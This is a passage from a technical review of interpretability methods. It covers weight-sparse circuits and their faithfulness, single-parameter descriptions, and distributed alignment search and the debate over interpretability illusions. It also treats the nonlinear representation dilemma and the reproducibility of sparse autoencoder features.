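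Gao and colleagues tested a prediction from their account of nested lists. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average to detect nesting. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model respond as if the list were not nested. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The main circuit has few parts, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

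A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens prediction. Wider models improve both, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. One of them writes in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to train a special model is a downside, but that they accept it because it makes the circuits so clean.

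### Sparse circuits that misdescribe their model

Circuits in models with sparse weights can still have the cancellation problem. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on children's stories and repeated the main experiment. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then checked whether the circuits worked the way the models did.

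One check used a nonsense task, in which the model must continue a sentence with "when" if the name in it is female and "is" if it is male. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. The difference is reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled that circuit from parts that do other things.

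Other circuits got the right answers differently from the full model. In one, an attention head attended equally to every token instead of attending back to the name as it normally does. This worked only because the remaining value channels responded only to names. In another, a node seemed to detect questions but did not do so in the full model.

In the most telling check, Drori searched for circuits using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always have different genders, then tested them on sentences where both people have the same gender. A circuit can choose the right pronoun in the original sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works on the new sentences, where the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that performed well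 on the original sentences, but many of those circuits were almost always wrong on the new ones.

These failures are partly due to Drori's choices. He replaced missing nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which he suspects would have been more faithful. Normalisation also artificially improved the circuits' results. With most of the network gone, the final vector is short, and normalisation scales it up, which makes a weak signal look strong. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably improve their answers on new prompts. Drori concludes that the search is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

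In a comment on the post, a developer of parameter decomposition recommends the remedy used in VPD, an adversary that chooses which discarded nodes to ablate. The commenter also suspects that recent neuron circuits have this weakness, but hasn't checked. Arora and colleagues may have less of this problem in their 200-neuron circuits, because they ranked neurons by a score instead of training masks to find a convenient combination.

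### Describing one weight at a time

Removing many parts at once causes the cancellation problem, so another approach is to remove a single weight from the intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of MLP weights in two sparse and two dense models. For each weight, they found the tokens where removing it changed the predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

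They tested a rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Write L₀ for the loss of the original model, L_∅ for the loss without the weight, and L_f for the loss when the weight works only where the rule f applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀).

A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75. Restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply must recover at most 0.25, and the rule can't cover more than half of all tokens. Without these limits, "always" would be a perfect rule for every weight.

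According to the abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of weights in a sparse model have a single short description. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on one new sample of text, and the share whose rule passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
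| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made reliable descriptions about six times as common. The four models ranked in the same order when other thresholds were used and when other language models wrote the rules, although the rates moved by up to 30 percentage points.

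The paper adds that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but mainly because most are zero. About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model have no reliable rule. Some may matter in ways the rules can't capture, since nearly all the rules refer to a token and one or two of its neighbours, and none could express the condition "inside an open string". Others have so little effect that there is nothing to describe. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss in the sparse models passed the strict test.

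A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. One neuron in the code model appears to detect numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for numbers with one digit, two digits, three digits and so on. The label "detects numbers" was correct but left out these smaller operations. Each test also removes only one weight, so it can miss that weight's role if other weights compensate.

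### From a sparse model to a dense one

The low rates for dense models suggest that single weights are poor units in the networks people use, so a sparse model helps us understand dense ones only if the two compute in similar ways. Gao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they do. Mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models, and both kinds of model fail on long nested lists. But a dense model could fail on long lists for a reason other than a diluted average.

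To connect a sparse model more closely to an existing dense one, the researchers trained the sparse model together with "bridges" between the two. At each attention and MLP block, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Training also runs hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. This forces the two models to keep compatible information at each stage.

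Gao and colleagues then changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Changing a channel that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" made it more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. The dense model therefore has directions that correspond to these channels and can influence its output. The experiments don't show whether it computes those variables by the same steps as the sparse model.

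Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it can favour features that suit the sparse model better than the dense one. They suggest using bridged models for narrow topics such as deception or refusal, where a sparse model would have to match only a small part of a large one.

VPD avoids the translation because its components are parts of the dense model's own weights. Its circuit for one pronoun has 150 components, while the sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, but the tasks are different and only the VPD circuit has been tested adversarially. Drori proposes searching for circuits in sparse and dense models again, using a method that has passed a faithfulness test, to see whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller.

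## When is a compact description a fact about the network?

Drori's searches produced small circuits that got the right answers using a different computation from the full model's. A search for new axes can go wrong in the same way, and the risk is greater because there are infinitely many possible directions instead of a fixed list of units. When such a search finds a variable along one direction, the network may store the variable there, or the direction may act like that variable only when someone intervenes on it.

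### Searching for a variable with a rotation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual method for finding such directions. DAS starts with a short hypothesized algorithm that has named intermediate variables, such as "are the first two items equal?". If the network implements the algorithm, changing the part of the network that holds a variable should affect the output in the same way as changing that variable in the algorithm. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction.

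To test it, DAS runs the network on a base input and a source input, and records the activation vectors h_b and h_s at one place. It rotates both vectors with a matrix R, replaces k of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back:

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − D) R h_b + D R h_s].

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others. The network then continues from h′. The algorithm predicts the output for the base input with one variable taken from the source. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, to make the network's output match this prediction. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

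Writing P for RᵀDR, the intervention becomes

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

P projects onto the k chosen directions, so only the subspace they span matters. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses k by repeating the search with different values and keeping the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns k during the search.

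Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a linear network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer turns the input by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. Suppose we hypothesize that it stores p and q as separate variables. If so, the output for the base input (0, 1) should change to "true" when we replace its value of p with the one from the source input (1, 1). Swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false" and the hypothesis fails in these coordinates. But if we first rotate the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first one produces the hidden vector for (1, 1), and the output changes to "true" as predicted.

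In trained networks, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100 per cent on two tasks. One network judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. DAS found subspaces for the two inner equalities. The other network, a language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. There, DAS found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word implies the second" (for example, "dog" implies "mammal").

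Closer inspection showed that the language model's subspace could be split into one representation for each word, but the equality network's subspaces couldn't be split this way. The swap in the language model had therefore copied both words, and their relation with them. So a perfect IIA doesn't distinguish a network that has computed a relation from one that only represents the items being related. It shows that, for the swaps tested, replacing these coordinates changes the output as if the variable had changed.

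### A direction that works only under intervention

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a subspace can pass this test without carrying the variable in normal operation. The construction needs a disconnected direction, whose value varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, whose value could affect the output but hardly varies between inputs.

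Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Suppose a layer's activation vector is (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input, and the rest of the network reads only the second coordinate. The layer then contributes nothing to the output on either input. Swapping the first coordinate has no effect because the network ignores it, and swapping the second has no effect because it is 0 both times. Now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, the first axis of the rotation R from the earlier examples. The two vectors have components 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, which differ by √2, so

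h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1).

The layer now contributes 1 because the swap took a difference from the coordinate the network doesn't use and wrote part of it into the coordinate the network uses.

Such a direction can even score perfectly. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that copies its input x to the output through three hidden units, with h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit appears to carry all of x to the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden vector to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. Patching the third unit also gives 5, so DAS could choose either direction.

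An MLP block can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on Wang and colleagues' name task. To choose the right name, the model uses the order in which the two names first appear. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to later heads through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in between.

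The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowers the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A drop above 100 per cent means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched part | Drop in preference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
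| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference, but patching the entire MLP doesn't lower it at all. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which W_out maps to zero, also eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, since patching the whole stream also reverses the preference and removing the direction's disconnected part makes little difference. Patching this direction still flips more answers than patching the whole stream, so a direction can have a larger effect than the component that contains it without being an illusion.

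Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They also showed that patching along one direction is nearly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. This could explain why earlier researchers could successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### What the developers of DAS dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. They argue that the test for a disconnected part would also reject the third unit in the copying network, which everyone regards as a good direction. The part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 with this part alone, the output is only 1.8.

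That figure depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this example it removes the gap. The test still doesn't work, because the misleading direction now passes it too. The network has a single output, so the readable part of any direction points along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line always gives the source's output.

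Their stronger argument is that the copying network has no preferred basis. Its hidden layer can also be described with perpendicular axes along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). This doesn't change the network, but the first axis, the supposedly misleading one, now carries x to the output. The second varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the third could affect the output but is always zero.

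Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, but reply that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP activations with the residual stream. Calling the MLP direction an illusion therefore assumes that the boundary between the two is meaningful. That assumption is reasonable for the claim that a particular MLP carries the order of the names, because that claim is about a component.

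The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing, because it flipped only 4 per cent of the answers and they often see an IIA of around 85 per cent elsewhere. They point out that a 50 per cent drop in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's preference on this task averages about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. A drop of 46.7 per cent would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the model would still usually give the right answer.

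When Wu and colleagues ran the search, they got nearly the same numbers, an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to call the result. Patching the whole MLP is more informative than the label about where the model carries the order of the names. This patch copies everything the MLP computed on the source input and doesn't lower the preference, so either the MLP doesn't pass the information on, or it contains two contributions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely, because their results suggest that the same coincidence would be needed in many other MLPs.

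The new experiments also revealed a diffuse computation. The attention output in layer 8 reached an IIA of about 48 per cent, but no single head scored above zero, so a search of one head at a time would have missed the variable. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as most important reached less than 20 per cent even when combined.

### With nonlinear maps, almost any algorithm fits

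DAS uses a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes DAS with any learnable invertible function in place of R. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on this function, the test becomes meaningless. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it:

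- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on unaltered inputs.

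Sutter and colleagues think these are reasonable and prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights if its arithmetic is exact.

The proof works because the map can memorise the answers. Suppose it turns each hidden vector into a pair (z, n), where z is the value the algorithm gives the variable and n identifies the input. Swapping z between two inputs produces a pair (z′, n) that may never occur on a real input. The inverse map has to turn this pair into some hidden vector, but the definition doesn't restrict which one. It can be a vector that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts, which always exists by the third assumption, so the swap succeeds even if the network never calculates z.

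This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment on a network with three layers of 16 units, using both rotations and nonlinear maps. With rotations, IIA fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This suggested that the two equalities were easiest to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

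None of the maps worked for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then calculates the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map, since the first item seems to be present in the hidden vectors.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the name task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with the largest model at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Untrained models of all four sizes aligned perfectly. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their alignment was lower after training than before.

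Rotations gave more sensible scores, which approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model and rose roughly in line with its accuracy. A rotation followed by a swap applies the same linear operation to every input, so it is much less able to memorise answers than a nonlinear map. A nonlinear map can also calculate a variable that the network hasn't, such as the conjunction missing from Erramilli's restricted basis, making it look as if the network had computed it.

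Restricting the maps to rotations assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, which is partly what researchers want to find out. If a network stores a variable differently, a rotation will miss it. The difference between trained and untrained models is some evidence for the assumption, but Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that rotations sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. "The non-linear representation dilemma" is their name for the choice between an assumption that may be false and a test that proves nothing.

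### Several explanations can pass the same test

An explanation can score perfectly with simple maps and still not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could count the possible explanations. For one network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour and 159 mappings between its activations and an algorithm that pass the intervention test. Several algorithms can fit the same network, and a single algorithm can also fit it in different subspaces.

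A single unit can fit two different compact descriptions. Suppose its output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the unit computes "and". If "high" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". Both descriptions correctly predict the result of every intervention on the unit.

Choosing the smallest explanation may still leave many candidates. In the earlier network of 198 units that mostly cancel, thousands of two-unit circuits tie with ideal scores. But a large count can exaggerate the problem, because some explanations are equivalent. The "and" and "or" readings describe the same mechanism with the labels reversed, so a researcher can use either. Two explanations compete only when they predict different results for some intervention. Further experiments, such as adversarial ablations, can then rule one out.

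### Would another dictionary find the same features?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without a hypothesis about any task, so it can't memorise the answers that a hypothesis predicts. But its features depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in this seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. SAEs with the TopK rule were less stable than those with the standard penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

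The 30 per cent figure, however, depends on the sparsity level k and the amount of training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied both. After a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable across seeds for k = 64 and about 56 per cent for k = 128. At both settings, stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training, so a short run can make a dictionary look less reproducible than it would become with more training. For k = 256, stability stayed near zero throughout training.

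Unstable features also seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature reappears in an independently trained SAE. Across several models, layers and dictionary sizes, the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

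In an artificial dataset where they knew the true features, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that SAEs could recover the right subspace without agreeing on the directions inside it. For example, suppose a network's activations are spread evenly around a circle in some plane, and a dictionary has three directions for that plane, 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three together leaves the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty unchanged, so their final orientation depends on the random seed. If two runs differ by 60 degrees, each direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, and a comparison of features would show no match even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

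This answers part of Paulo and Belrose's criticism, since some of the difference between seeds is only in the choice of axes. It doesn't make the individual features more trustworthy. If a circuit diagram has a node for one of the three directions, a diagram from another run would show a different direction, so the plane would be a better node. Stability across seeds also doesn't determine how large a dictionary should be, since a broad feature and the narrow ones it splits into could both be stable.

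A different check is to train the SAE on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of many sizes and randomising their weights in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as those of trained networks. A language model's explanations of the SAE features also scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

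These explanations could be accurate. A random transformer still carries information about which token it received, because the residual stream starts with that token's vector. A feature that responds to the word "import" may therefore be present in the activations even though the network didn't learn it. Heap and colleagues treat the usual scores as useful but insufficient, and call for measures of how abstract a feature is. Their result weakens comparisons that rely only on automated descriptions. It matters less for circuits found by ablation, because an untrained network can't make verbs agree with their subjects and so has no such behaviour to trace.

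### Checks on a new set of axes

The result of a search needs to be tested on new inputs, and it matters how these differ from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps did well on an ordinary test set but failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiment with facts, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction that makes the model repeat the source's answer will always succeed on such a pair. A better test would hold back whole groups of names, facts or sentence patterns from training.

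Random rotations are a good baseline for any measurement that depends on the axes, such as the number of neurons in a circuit or the matching scores of de Varda and colleagues. They don't work as a baseline for DAS, because DAS searches over all rotations and can undo any rotation applied beforehand. Comparing the learned direction with a random one is a fairer test, but too easy to pass. In 768 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/768 of the squared distance between two activation vectors, so swapping along it will usually do almost nothing.

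A harder baseline runs the same search on a task where it should fail. One such task is to search an untrained copy of the network. This would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer map in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because the map scored as high on the untrained network as on the trained one. Another is to search for a variable with arbitrary values, which shows how much the map can memorise. Researchers who study probes developed this control for the same reason.

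Repeating the search from different starting points shows whether the data determine the answer, provided the comparison is between subspaces and not individual axes. If P and Q project onto two subspaces with k dimensions each, a simple measure is

overlap = tr(PQ)/k.

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is 1 if they are identical and averages k/d if they are random subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The two dictionaries on the circle have an overlap of 1. If several searches find subspaces with the same IIA but little overlap, the network probably has no unique subspace for the variable, or the test is too weak to identify it. We can't use the overlap to compare separately trained networks directly, because their residual axes are mostly unrelated.

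The last check is to count how much complexity has moved from the circuit into the transformation. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, specifying one direction takes 767 numbers, a k-dimensional subspace takes k(768 − k), and a full rotation takes 294,528. Each of Marks and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-70M has two matrices containing 33.6 million numbers in total, about half as many as the model itself, and they trained several dictionaries for every layer. A circuit with fewer than 100 nodes is therefore a short description only if the reader already has the dictionaries.

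Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex probe. One proposal was to measure the total length of the description, including the probe and its remaining errors. Another was to report accuracy at several levels of complexity, which is easy to do for a change of basis. Sutter and colleagues already do this when they compare rotations with nonlinear maps of one to eight layers.

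It also matters when the transformation's parameters were chosen. Training fixes an SAE's millions of parameters before anyone picks a task, and the same dictionary can serve many tasks. DAS fits far fewer parameters, but it fits them to the hypothesis being tested. The arithmetic networks are the clearest case on both counts, because the task almost completely determines their Fourier axes and discrete logarithms. That leaves so little to choose in the transformation that the compactness has to come from the network.
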